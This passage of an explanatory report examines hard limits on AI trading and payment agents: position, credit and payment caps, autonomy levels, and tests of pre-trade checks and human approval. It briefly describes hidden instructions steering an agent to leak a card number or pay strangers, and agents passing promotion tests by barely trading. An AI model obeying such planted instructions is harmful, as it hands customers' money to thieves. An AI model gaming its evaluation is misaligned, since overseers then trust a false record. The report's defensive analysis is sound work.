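| Order | Holding if it fills | $500 order cap | $1,500 company cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | $1,000 | Pass | Pass |
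| 3 | $1,500 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | $2,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | $2,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | $2,000 | Pass | Fail |

With only the order cap, the agent could put the whole account into the pump maker in 20 orders. Robinhood tested a version of its agent on employees in which scheduled tasks could run as often as every minute. At that rate, 20 orders would take 20 minutes.

For the company cap to work, the software has to count orders that are still waiting:

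shares held + open buy orders + new order ≤ $1,500

If the cap ignored open orders, the agent could place six limit orders at $38 while the price was $40. All six would pass and could fill if the price dropped. The customer also has to decide what happens when $1,500 of shares rises to $1,800. Blocking further purchases makes sense, but automatically selling the extra $300 would reduce a successful position solely because of the cap.

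The misread instruction that cost the customer $3,000 in the earlier example would have cost her $450 with this cap.

The company cap would still let the agent buy $1,500 each of the pump maker, its valve supplier and a rival, putting 45 percent of the account into one bet on factory spending. An industry cap would prevent this if the software put all three in the same industry. A $7,000 cap on total exposure would keep $3,000 in cash at the start, turning Wang's prompt rule into a hard limit.

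The customer can also restrict which securities the agent trades and which types of order it places. A list of permitted securities might exclude companies whose shares rarely trade, because a false story can move their prices most easily. A market order can exceed a dollar cap. An overnight order for 12 shares passes the check at the last price of $40, or $480 in total, but costs $528 if the shares open at $44. Allowing only limit orders prevents this. The software should also reject limit prices far from the current price, so that an agent can't get around the rule by offering $60.

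A cap on the share of market volume is useful when a broker applies it to the combined orders of all its customers' agents. A single $10,000 account trades too little for the cap to matter. Suppose about 10,000 of the pump maker's shares change hands every five minutes, and 400 agents each want to sell 25. If the broker limited agents to 5 percent of that volume, they could sell 500 shares every five minutes, so the 10,000 shares would reach the market over 100 minutes instead of all at once. The broker would then need a fair way to decide whose order goes first. It should also base the limit on normal volume, because the selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash sped up as panicked trading raised the volume.

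Caps on the size of orders and positions don't prevent overtrading, because an agent can buy and sell the same $500 of shares all day. Finder puts total trading in Robinhood's agentic accounts at more than $1.6 billion. The accounts held about $250 million in late October, so the agents seem to have traded more than six times that amount in about five months. A daily cap on the number or total value of orders would limit overtrading.

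A loss limit needs a reference value. The customer might stop the agent after a loss of 3 percent in a day, or after a drawdown of 10 percent from the account's highest value. If the account grows from $10,000 to $11,000, the drawdown limit stops trading at $9,900. The software has to adjust for deposits, because otherwise adding $500 would hide a $500 loss. When the account reaches the limit, the software should block new orders and alert the customer instead of selling everything, since forced sales can deepen a crash. A loss limit can't prevent the loss from an overnight fall from $40 to $28, so the company cap matters more for a share that can drop suddenly.

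A kill switch stops an agent from trading, and can cancel its open orders, without relying on the model. A complete one has to revoke the agent's token, cancel its open orders, and then check the account again, since an order may have filled in the meantime. Finder says Robinhood customers can pause or disconnect an agent with one tap. But if customers' agents work like the version that employees tested, pausing leaves submitted orders open, and the customer has to find and cancel them.

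Software can also operate the switch, for example after five rejected orders in a minute, which is useful when an agent trades while its owner is asleep. *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot* (Hammer, 2026) reports that, according to the terms, Robinhood's planned Loops might carry out orders even in extreme volatility.

### Limits on credit

The simplest credit limit is a cash account that only lets the agent buy shares and sell those it already holds. The customer can then lose her $10,000 but can't owe the broker money. A cash account also slows the agent down a little, because US share sales take one business day to settle.

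If she uses margin, the US Federal Reserve's Regulation T generally lets her broker lend up to half the purchase price of shares. This is called a 50 percent initial margin requirement. She can therefore buy up to $20,000 of shares with her $10,000. If she does, a 10 percent fall in their price costs her 20 percent of her own stake, or equity.

A second requirement, called maintenance margin, applies for as long as she owes the money. FINRA's minimum for ordinary shares is equity of 25 percent of their current value. The fall that brings an account down to the minimum is:

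fall = 1 − (loan ÷ starting value of shares) ÷ (1 − maintenance requirement)

With a $10,000 loan and $20,000 of shares, this gives a fall of one third (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.75). The shares are then worth $13,333 and her equity is $3,333, exactly 25 percent of their value. Any further fall breaches the requirement.

| Loan | Shares bought | Equity lost after a 10% fall | Fall that reaches 25% maintenance |
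|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 10% | Not applicable |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | 15% | 56% |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | 20% | 33% |

Brokers can set stricter requirements, especially for volatile shares. If the maintenance requirement were 40 percent, the account with the $10,000 loan would reach it after its shares fell only 17 percent.

Fixing a margin breach by selling shares means selling more than the shortfall. After a 40 percent fall, her shares are worth $12,000 and her equity is $2,000, which is $1,000 short of the required $3,000. She can add $1,000 in cash or sell $4,000 of shares, since her $2,000 equity is 25 percent of the remaining $8,000. Brokers can usually sell the shares without asking her, so the next time her agent runs, the account may no longer match its plan.

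A hard limit on borrowing should be a fixed dollar amount, because a percentage limit lets the loan grow when the shares rise. If the $20,000 of shares rises to $24,000, her equity is $14,000, which supports $28,000 of shares under a 50 percent limit. The agent could then borrow another $4,000 just when its record looks best, and a later fall in price would affect a larger position.

US rules on borrowing for short-term trades changed on 4 June 2026. Previously, a customer who made four or more day trades (buying and selling the same security on the same day) in five business days in a margin account generally counted as a "pattern day trader" and needed at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA (2026) replaced the whole rule, including the trade count and the $25,000 minimum, with new standards for margin during the trading day. Brokers that need more time have until 20 October 2027 to switch.

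The old minimum wasn't meant for AI agents, but it would have stopped our customer's agent from day trading freely on margin. An agent can trade this way without its owner having to watch the market all day. During the transition, customers with identical agents may face different rules because their brokers switched at different times. If our customer wants to keep the old restriction, she now needs a broker or software that lets her set a limit, such as three day trades a week.

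Short selling is harder to contain. If an agent sells $500 of shares short and the price rises, its position grows as it loses money, whereas a losing purchase shrinks. The order cap limits the position's size only on the first day. Software could buy the shares back automatically at a set loss, but many agents doing this at once would push the price up further, just as a stop-loss cascade pushes it down. The safest hard limit is to forbid short sales. For shares, Finder lists only long positions among the things Robinhood's agents can trade.

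A simple dollar cap on orders may not limit the risk of trading options. A standard US contract covers 100 shares, so one contract on the pump maker covers $4,000 of stock at today's price. If a call costs $1 per share, a $500 order buys five contracts, which cover $20,000 of shares, twice the value of the account. The customer can lose only the $500, but she can easily lose all of it. If the agent instead sells one put that lets the buyer sell at $40, it receives $100 and may later have to buy 100 shares for $4,000. A limit only on money going out would allow this order. For options, the software has to calculate the largest possible loss and the value of the underlying shares, as well as the price of the order.

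Robinhood already decides which options strategies each customer may use, based partly on their investor profile. Cash accounts don't support its Level 3 strategies, according to Robinhood's *Options investing*. Finder reports that agents can't place options orders with several parts. These are hard limits in the sense used here, because an agent can't get a higher level through persuasion.

### Limits on payments

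A payment limit has to control who gets paid as well as how much. The first measure is to give the agent a separate account. If the agent can access only the $10,000 in that account, a mistake can't affect the customer's salary or savings. This works only if the account isn't automatically topped up from her bank when the balance drops, because the agent could then lose more than $10,000.

For bank transfers, she can restrict the agent to approved payees. The safest list contains only accounts in her own name, which still lets an agent like Public's move spare cash between her bank and her investments. The agent must not be able to add payees to the list. A one-day wait before a new payee becomes active would give her time to notice an addition she didn't make.

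Robinhood offers a virtual card that outside agents can use for purchases, with a different number from the customer's real card. According to Fortune, the customer can delete the virtual card at any time and get an alert when a purchase exceeds an amount she chooses. A monthly limit is compulsory if she turns off approval of each purchase, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. The agent can see the virtual card's number, settings and history but nothing else in her Robinhood accounts.

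The agent finds the product and reaches the checkout by itself, then fetches the card number from Robinhood. A hidden instruction could make it type that number into a thief's website. If purchases don't need approval and the monthly limit is $200, the thief could take up to $200. If the limit resets on the first of the month, a thief who took $200 on the last day of the month could take another $200 the next day. The monthly limit doesn't restrict which sellers the agent can pay.

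Signed mandates would add that restriction. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, the customer uses a secret digital key to sign a mandate, a statement of what she has authorized. She signs the exact purchase and price if she is present, or if she will be away, she signs conditions in advance, such as the product, the highest price and an expiry date. Anyone can check the signature, and changing a single figure makes it invalid.

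Suppose she signs a mandate for one news feed at up to $8 a month. The agent presents it to the seller, and the payment company checks the signature, the seller and the amount. If a hidden instruction later makes the agent try to pay $500 to a stranger, the payment company should refuse because no mandate covers the payment. This protection depends on keeping the signing key away from the agent and on how narrow the mandate is. A mandate to "buy whatever data you need for up to $500" would cover an expensive and useless feed.

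AP2 needs sellers and payment companies to support it, and Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. The card networks can reach sellers more easily, since most already take their cards. Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce replace the card number with a token for the agent to use. A stolen token is less useful to a thief than a card number if the network accepts it only from that agent and within the customer's limits.

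Very small payments need a cap on the running total. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, a website can answer an agent's request with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request without asking anyone. If a price quote costs one cent, an agent stuck in a loop that buys one quote per second would spend $36 an hour, or $864 a day.

The Machine Payments Protocol, by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, can prevent this. At the start of a session, the agent's wallet can lock up a fixed sum, and the agent then pays out of that sum. If the sum is $5, the loop can cost no more than $5, as long as the agent can't open another session when the money runs out. Mao and colleagues consider this protocol the most mature of those they reviewed.

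### Which settings customers can switch off

Robinhood's controls differ between its own agents, outside agents and the credit card.

| | In-app agent | Outside agent | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money within reach | Dedicated account | Dedicated account | Card's available credit |
| Approval of each transaction | On by default | Not yet available to everyone | Optional |
| Can the customer go without approval? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
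| What then limits the total? | Money in the account | Money in the account | Compulsory monthly limit |

For outside agents, Finder reported in November that approvals were still being introduced and that some customers didn't have them. Those customers have to rely on the agent to ask before it trades. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and its help page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. An approval that depends on the agent following an instruction has the same weakness as a limit in a prompt, because the agent may not follow it.

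Robinhood customers who let an agent shop without approving each purchase must set a monthly limit, but those who let it trade without approving each trade face no similar requirement. Hammer writes that customers can limit the amounts available for trading, which may just mean choosing how much to put in the account. That would limit a customer's total loss if the agent can't borrow, but it wouldn't stop the agent from putting everything into one company. Robinhood's help pages describe no cap per order or per company. The employee agreement allowed for margin accounts, in which testers could lose more than they had put in, but customers' terms may differ.

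Public's customers approve a workflow in advance instead of each trade. Finder describes SoFi's Composer similarly, as a tool that executes strategies the customer has already reviewed. This takes less effort than approving every trade, and the agent can't switch to a new strategy without approval. But the customer approves the rule without knowing which trades it will produce. A workflow that buys $500 of a stock whenever it drops 2 percent in a day looks cautious but could buy 20 times during a long decline.

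Webull, another US broker, lets customers connect outside agents that can trade futures and event contracts as well as shares, according to Finder. Futures have borrowing built in, because a trader puts down only a fraction of the contract's value. To keep her agent away from credit, a customer there needs both a cash account for shares and a permission scope that excludes futures.

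## Which permissions should go with which level of autonomy?

How tight these limits should be depends largely on how closely someone watches the agent. An agent that trades while its owner sleeps should control less money than one that needs approval for every order. Published scales of autonomy describe how much an agent does before a person steps in, but the main ones don't limit how much the agent may spend, borrow or pay.

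### Scales of autonomy

Engineers sorted automation into levels long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. Carmakers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving cars.

For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

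- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's tasks at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential.
- An observer can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't otherwise intervene.

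Two autonomy scales made for finance have four levels each. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In trading, these levels correspond to fetching market data, proposing trades, submitting approved orders, and trading and adapting alone. Mao and colleagues distinguish advisory, supervised, delegated and fully autonomous agents. A supervised agent can carry out preapproved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. People review a delegated agent's work only periodically.

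Level numbers mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an older scale, on which a level 3 system works with a person as an equal. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, the agent leads and the user advises. A broker that advertises a "level 3" agent therefore tells its customers very little unless it names the scale.

### Autonomy, capability and authority

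Autonomy describes who must approve the agent's actions. Capability is what the agent can do, and authority is what its account permits. An agent can have a lot of one and little of another.

Capability is the easiest to confuse with the others, because it seems natural to give a better model more freedom. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for company software, treats capability only as an upper bound on autonomy. A company first assesses what the agent can do, then decides how much of that to allow, based on the risk and on whether mistakes can be reversed. The researchers all work at ExxonMobil, which deliberately runs a highly capable data-engineering agent at a lower level of autonomy than it could handle. They compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's signature.

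Authority can stay low even when autonomy is high. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. A trading equivalent would be an agent that never asks permission but has a cash account containing $500, which is the most it can lose. An agent that asks before every order could lose much more through one careless approval if its account allows margin and options.

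Users are likely to approve orders carelessly when an agent asks often. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", in which users stop reading what they approve. If our customer has approved 50 sensible orders in a row, she will probably give the 51st less thought. Approval then adds little protection, so she has to rely on the account's limits.

An agent's authority should also depend on the type of action. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) recommends delegating more only when a decision is sufficiently verifiable, reversible and bounded relative to its consequences. A small share purchase does fairly well on this test because the customer can sell the shares, though perhaps at a lower price. A loan does worse because it lets her lose more than she put in. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to reverse.

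### An illustrative set of permissions

The table below is the author's own synthesis, not a published proposal, and its amounts are examples for the customer with $10,000. At every level, the agent can place only limit orders and can't sell short or trade options.

| | Research only | Drafts orders | Trades after approval of each order | Trades within a preapproved plan | Trades unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
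| Orders | None | Prepares them, but can't send them | $1,000 per order, $3,000 per company | $500 per order, $1,500 per company, $7,000 in total | $250 per order, $500 per company, $3,000 in total |
| Credit | None | None | Loan of up to $2,000, with separate approval | None | None |
| Payments | None | None | $50 a month, with approval of each | One named news feed, $8 a month | One named news feed, $8 a month |
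| Loss that stops new purchases | Not needed | Not needed | $2,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Log | Sources and advice | Also drafts and her changes | Also approvals and refusals | Also the plan and each check against it | Also model version, full prompt and everything the agent read |
| Customer's duty | Decides and trades herself | Checks and sends each order | Reads the reasons before approving | Approves the plan and reviews trades weekly | Responds to alerts the same day and reviews trades weekly |

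The limits get tighter as the customer becomes less involved. If she moves from approving a plan to letting the agent trade unattended, she saves time but has to accept smaller positions. Brokers may dislike this arrangement, because customers would trade the least money through their most automated product.

A preapproved plan needs terms that ordinary software can check. Software can check "Buy 12 shares of the pump maker at no more than $40, and sell them if the price reaches $36", but not "Buy 12 more if the earnings report is good", because somebody has to decide what counts as good. If the model decides, that part of the plan is effectively unattended and should have the tighter limits. The customer could instead require sales growth of at least 5 percent, as reported in a data feed that the agent can't edit.

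On this scale, Robinhood's in-app agent trades after approval by default and becomes unattended when the customer switches approval off. Public's agents and SoFi's Composer mostly follow preapproved plans. Finder's *What happens to your money* describes Coinbase's agent as trading from an isolated sub-account, within limits the customer sets on capital, trade size and permitted assets. This arrangement comes closest to the table's approach of granting autonomy with little authority.

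### The largest loss at each level

A loss limit doesn't cap the loss at its own figure, because prices can jump while the market is closed. Suppose the unattended agent has lost $499, just short of its $500 limit. It can still bring its holdings up to $3,000. If every one of those companies became worthless overnight, the customer would have lost $3,499. For an agent that can only buy shares with the account's own cash:

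largest loss ≈ loss limit + most it can hold in shares

This works only if the loss limit stays in force until the customer lifts it. A limit that resets every morning would let the agent lose another $500 each day.

The table assumes that the limits work and that the customer adds no money. It leaves out interest, trading costs and subscriptions. The two middle columns start from a fresh account that has bought as much as it can.

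| | One company becomes worthless | All its shares fall 30% overnight | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only, or drafts orders | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Trades after approval of each order | $3,000 | $3,600 | $12,000 |
| Trades within a preapproved plan | $1,500 | $2,100 | $8,000 |
| Trades unattended | $500 | $900 | $3,500 |

The zeros cover only what the agent does on its own, and the customer can still lose money by following its advice. The $12,000 is her whole account plus the $2,000 loan. She would have to approve at least 12 orders to put that much at risk, which is a useful safeguard if she reads them.

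The last column shows the worst case, in which every company the agent owns fails. A 30 percent fall in one mid-sized company's share price after bad results is much more likely.

Short selling would remove the ceiling on the customer's losses. If the unattended agent sold $500 of the pump maker's shares short at $40 and a takeover offer raised the price to $120 overnight, she would lose $1,000, twice the company limit. At $200, she would lose $2,000.

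### Moving up

A new agent should start by researching or drafting orders, since its mistakes lose no money until somebody acts on them. Before it gets more autonomy, it should pass tests on recorded or simulated market days. Feng and colleagues propose finding the least supervision an agent needs by running it through a set of tasks with no human help, then repeating the tasks with more help each time until it reaches a required score. An agent that follows its trading plan only when somebody checks each order isn't ready to trade without approval.

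Researchers have already built some suitable tests. In *ReguSim* (2026), agents trade in a simulated market where software checks each order against fixed rules. Some agents had few orders rejected partly because they hardly traded. A test for promotion to more autonomy therefore needs a minimum number of orders, or an agent could pass by not trading. Nandi and colleagues offer replayable tests of what a control blocks and lets through. In their trials, a reminder to behave properly affected two models differently, so a pass with one model is weak evidence about another.

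After the tests, the agent needs a period of real operation without serious errors. Three months at one decision per trading day gives only about 63 decisions. Even if none of them is a serious error, the true error rate could still be nearly 5 percent by the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier, or about one error a month. Promotion should therefore depend on the number of decisions, not the number of weeks. It shouldn't depend on profit, because it takes years to tell skill from luck.

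Records from supervised trading can also make the agent look better than it is. If the customer refuses five bad orders in a month, her account shows no losses from them, but the agent would have placed all five on its own. Her refusals should count against the agent, unless she refused for an unrelated reason, such as needing the cash.

### Reviewing changes and moving down

A change of model or prompt should trigger a new review of the agent. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompt, tools and environment, so a change to any of them requires renewal, though a minor change could get a quicker review. Han also wants firms to renew an agent's authority when its model or the arrangement of its components changes. In one of his credit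 experiments, a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold for a loan.

Our customer could review the agent by replaying the same 300 saved mornings and comparing the new orders with the old ones. Until she has done this, the agent should only draft orders. A broker could run the comparison for its in-app agent, but may never find out that an outside provider has updated its model. Han also found that keeping a hosted model on the same version doesn't preserve everything that affects its decisions. Regular retests are therefore sensible even when nobody has announced a change.

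An agent's level of autonomy should drop automatically when something goes wrong. For example, the agent could go back to only drafting orders if it reaches its loss limit, tries to pay somebody who isn't on its list, or has five orders rejected in a day. A single rejected order shouldn't trigger the change, because it may just be a rounding error. A person should have to approve any move back up, because an agent that could restore its own permissions would have no real limit.

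When an agent's permissions shrink, orders already waiting need to be checked again. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, numbers each version of an agent's permissions. Suppose the software approves an order under version 41, but the agent's trading limit shrinks before the order leaves the queue, creating version 42. The software rejects the order and checks it again under the new limit. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. With a real broker, a limit order might already be at the exchange when the agent loses its permission, so the broker would also have to cancel it.

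Demoting the agent can create a new risk, because the agent can no longer carry out its plan to sell the pump maker's shares at $36. As with a loss limit, the broker should alert the customer instead of selling everything.

### Should credit and payments stay closed at the highest level?

Robinhood's chief executive, Tenev, wants agents to have far more permissions than the table gives them. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, he told CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent". An agent saves its owner less time if it has to wait for a person before paying a bill or moving cash. Customers can already borrow and send money themselves, so it may seem arbitrary to stop them from delegating these tasks.

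Moving cash may be a better use of an agent than picking shares. Pan (2026), in *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, reports that some online accounts paid 3.3 to 5 percent interest, while the average checking account paid roughly 0.1 percent. Moving $10,000 from an account paying 0.1 percent to one paying 4 percent would earn an extra $390 a year, without the agent having to predict any prices.

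The main argument against letting an agent pay anyone is that a single mistaken payment can be irreversible. In February 2026 a cryptocurrency trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent everything it held, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. According to Finder, an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and told it to "make no mistakes". If our unattended agent could pay anyone any amount, its largest possible loss would rise from $3,500 to the full $10,000, whatever the limits on its share purchases.

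*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, uses a mathematical model to show that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and that detecting the harm or trying to undo it is no substitute. The result assumes that no review can stop the action in time. That assumption fits an instant transfer that nobody has to approve, but not a payment that waits a day for the customer's approval. The result therefore supports strict checks before payment more than a complete ban.

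The Lobstar Wilde case supports the same conclusion, since a $10 cap on each transfer would have prevented most of the loss. An unattended agent can reasonably pay a named seller a small fixed amount, or move cash between accounts in the customer's own name. Finder reports that Coinbase compares its version to giving the agent a gift card.

Even safe transfers could cause trouble if millions of agents made them at once. Pan reports that Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned of an "agentic bank run" in which software constantly moves deposits to whichever bank pays the most interest. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the idea "completely overdone" because customers can already switch quickly online. They can, but most don't bother, and an agent would do it for them.

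The case for letting an agent open credit is weaker. Borrowing multiplies a strategy's gains and losses, and no careful test has shown that these agents beat an index fund. Borrowing also adds interest and the risk of forced sales while nobody is watching. A customer who wants to borrow can approve the loan herself, since approval takes a minute and should rarely be needed.

### Fixed limits or adjustable ones

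Fixed dollar limits are easy to understand and test, but they suit some accounts badly. A $500 company limit is 5 percent of our customer's $10,000 account but 29 percent of a $1,700 account, which is roughly the average size at Robinhood. A percentage limit solves that problem but lets the agent risk more money after a lucky run. Using the lower of $500 and 5 percent avoids both problems.

Account size is also a poor measure of wealth. A $10,000 account may be one customer's life savings, while another customer could easily afford to lose that much. Brokers ask customers about their income and savings, but the answers can be out of date or untrue, so it is safer to use them to lower a limit than to raise it.

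A customer's investing experience matters most when she approves orders, because an experienced investor is more likely to notice a bad one. It matters much less when the agent trades unattended, since she isn't looking at the orders.

Market conditions are a better reason to adjust limits. Shajari points out that a severe disruption can invalidate the evidence behind an agent's permissions even if the agent hasn't changed. An agent tested only in calm markets might then get smaller position limits, need approval for each order, or only make recommendations. However, if every broker used the same measure of turbulence, thousands of agents would change their behavior at once. A lower limit should therefore block purchases without forcing agents to sell.

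### Limits across accounts

Accounts that each stay within their limits can still be unsafe for the market together. If 10,000 customers' unattended agents each buy $500 of the pump maker's stock, none breaks a rule, but together they hold $5 million. At the trading volume assumed earlier, 10,000 shares every five minutes at $40, that is about 16 percent of a day's trading. Our customer could also open three accounts, each with its own agent, and end up with $1,500 in a company for which she had set a $500 limit. The broker can prevent this by applying her limit to all her accounts together.

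A broker could also cap the combined holdings or orders of all agents that use one model. Nagaraj and Lee favor reducing dependence on any single model, because adding agents that share a flaw doesn't dilute it. But *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) found that reducing this dependence prevents only some kinds of damage. Its simulated agents managed 5 percent of a market of 20 large US companies. Many automatically cut their holdings when prices became volatile or when their clients had lost 15 percent.

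Spreading the agents evenly over ten AI companies instead of a few made no measurable difference to the worst five-day falls they caused. Differences of opinion mostly moved money from one share to another, while the falls came from automatic rules that sold everything at once. Three changes to those rules together reduced the falls by 63 percent:

- The agents' thresholds for selling varied.
- The agents spread their trades over five days.
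- When the agents' combined trading passed 20 percent of normal daily volume, a cap held it to 10 percent.

Using several models reduced the fall in prices when false information reached only one of them. Prices fell by about 1.05 percent when 80 percent of agents used the affected model, but by 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equally popular models. Using more models made almost no difference when the same false information reached all of them.

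A cap on combined orders therefore protects mainly against simultaneous selling, and a cap on each model's share of accounts protects against a faulty or hacked model. The percentages are rough, because Kohli is a single independent researcher and his agents follow fixed rules and don't read news. They also apply to a market in which agents hold far more than the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts.

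Caps could also make prices less accurate. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed a share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models acted alike, but their trades corrected the price, and a cap would have slowed that correction. Unlike our customer's agent, however, these models had access to the gap between the price and the true value.

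No single broker can see all the agents that use one model. Kohli suggests that each broker report only the sum of its customers' trades, with random noise added to protect their privacy. The noise did no harm with ten million customers, but with 100,000 customers and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap on an extra 23 percent of days. Robinhood reported about 150,000 agentic accounts in September, so such a system would need several brokers or weaker privacy. To cap each model's share, brokers would also have to know which model each outside agent uses.

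## Do these limits hold up in tests, and what do they cost?

Hard limits have worked in tests so far, at little cost to small investors. Human approval is much less reliable. In one experiment, people approved more than half of an agent's unsafe requests when shown an ordinary prompt. Much of the evidence comes from simulations or from outside finance, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### Two Claude models under pre-trade checks

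The most direct test of pre-trade checks on language models is TradeGauntlet, the simulated market in which two Claude models sometimes traded with their own orders. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,440 sessions with Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Sonnet 5.5, each lasting 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model saw the waiting orders, its own trades and why any of its orders had been rejected, then replied with new orders.

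In half the sessions, the model had to buy 40 lots (fixed bundles of shares) as cheaply as possible. In the other half, it had to make a market, offering to buy and sell at the same time to earn the gap between the two prices. Half the prompts also contained a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

Some sessions limited only the agent's total position. In others, software rejected an order if it was too large for the market, spread the agent's offers over too many prices, or would have traded with the agent's own waiting orders. The strictest version also capped the combined size of the agent's waiting orders. Separate software monitored for self-trades and patterns that resemble spoofing.

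Neither model triggered an alert while buying. Every alert came from market making and was an accidental self-trade. For example, a model might leave a sell order at $40.10 and then place a buy order at $40.20. The table compares market-making sessions without checks to those with the strictest checks. "Two-sided trades" means the number of lots bought or the number sold, whichever is smaller.

| | Self-trades, no checks | Self-trades, checks | Two-sided trades, no checks | Two-sided trades, checks |
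|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 sessions | 0 of 30 | 22.9 lots | 18.1 lots |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The checks ended the self-trades but also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trades by about 15 percent. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule on how many prices it could offer, and only 16 would have caused self-trades. A broker concerned only about self-trades could use a narrower check, which would probably reduce two-sided trades less. On the buying task, the cap on waiting orders lowered Haiku's completed share of the order by 5 percentage points.

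The reminder made Sonnet trade with itself less often, without a measurable loss of trades. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its two-sided trades by about a fifth and had no measurable benefit. So a customer who copies a cautious prompt from one model to another may get a worse agent.

The study covers one simulated stock and two models from one company, with their extended reasoning switched off. About 7 percent of sessions were incomplete because the software couldn't read one of the model's replies.

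### Why zero alerts prove little

With the checks on, the monitoring software could only have counted zero self-trades, because the self-trade check rejected every order that would have traded with another of the agent's orders. Similarly, if a broker capped orders at $500 and flagged those above $750, no order would be flagged as long as the cap held. A year without a flag would show that the cap worked, but not that the agent had behaved well.

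Rejected orders are better evidence of an agent's behavior than completed trades. Sonnet still sent 16 orders that would have traded against its own orders, so the checks blocked the self-trades but didn't stop it from attempting them. If a customer moved such an agent to a broker without this check, the self-trades would probably return.

Checks that look at one order at a time can also miss misconduct spread over several orders, so Nandi and colleagues trained a stronger detector on whole sessions. It caught all 2,400 test sessions that their original rules had missed. However, they had trained it on sessions of the same kind, so it would probably do worse against new methods of misconduct. It also raised false alarms in 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker.

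The detector raised no false alarms in 400 sessions by other legitimate traders, including a small market maker. By the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier, the true false-alarm rate for these traders could still be about 0.75 percent. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts had one such session a day, staff would have over 1,100 false alarms to investigate daily at that rate.

### What legitimate traders lose

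In hour-long sessions with the full set of checks, the large market maker traded 75 percent less, largely because one rule repeatedly stopped it. The rule blocked new orders from a trader that had recently cancelled more than 90 percent of its orders. It targets traders who don't intend their orders to fill, but a market maker also cancels constantly as prices move.

Nandi and colleagues found that the effect of capping waiting orders depended on the size of the cap. A cap of twice the number of shares normally available at the best price didn't affect the small market maker or two programs that bought shares gradually. Halving the cap shut out the large market maker almost completely, and one buying program completed 20 percentage points less of its order.

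Our customer's orders for 25 shares of the pump maker are probably too small for a cap like this to affect them. She could still lose indirectly, because market makers who can't trade freely may offer everyone worse prices, but the simulation doesn't measure that.

### Do people read what they approve?

The Citigroup trade behind the 2022 flash crash shows that a professional can approve an order without reading the warnings. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed the value of the sale into the box for the number of units. This triggered 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed them, then clicked OK on a final confirmation that gave the total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

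Other staff didn't catch the mistake either. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks, found that a team covering for absent colleagues failed to react to 284 real-time alerts.

Automatic blocks and suspensions stopped about $418 billion of the $444 billion order, or 94 percent, and the trader cancelled what remained after 14 minutes. The selling algorithm sold only $1.4 billion of shares, partly because it was spreading the sale over the day. Citigroup still lost $48 million. A hard limit on the order's total value, like the one its New York desk already had, would have rejected the whole order.

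*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve bad requests from an AI agent. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
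|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so approval can't replace a hard limit.

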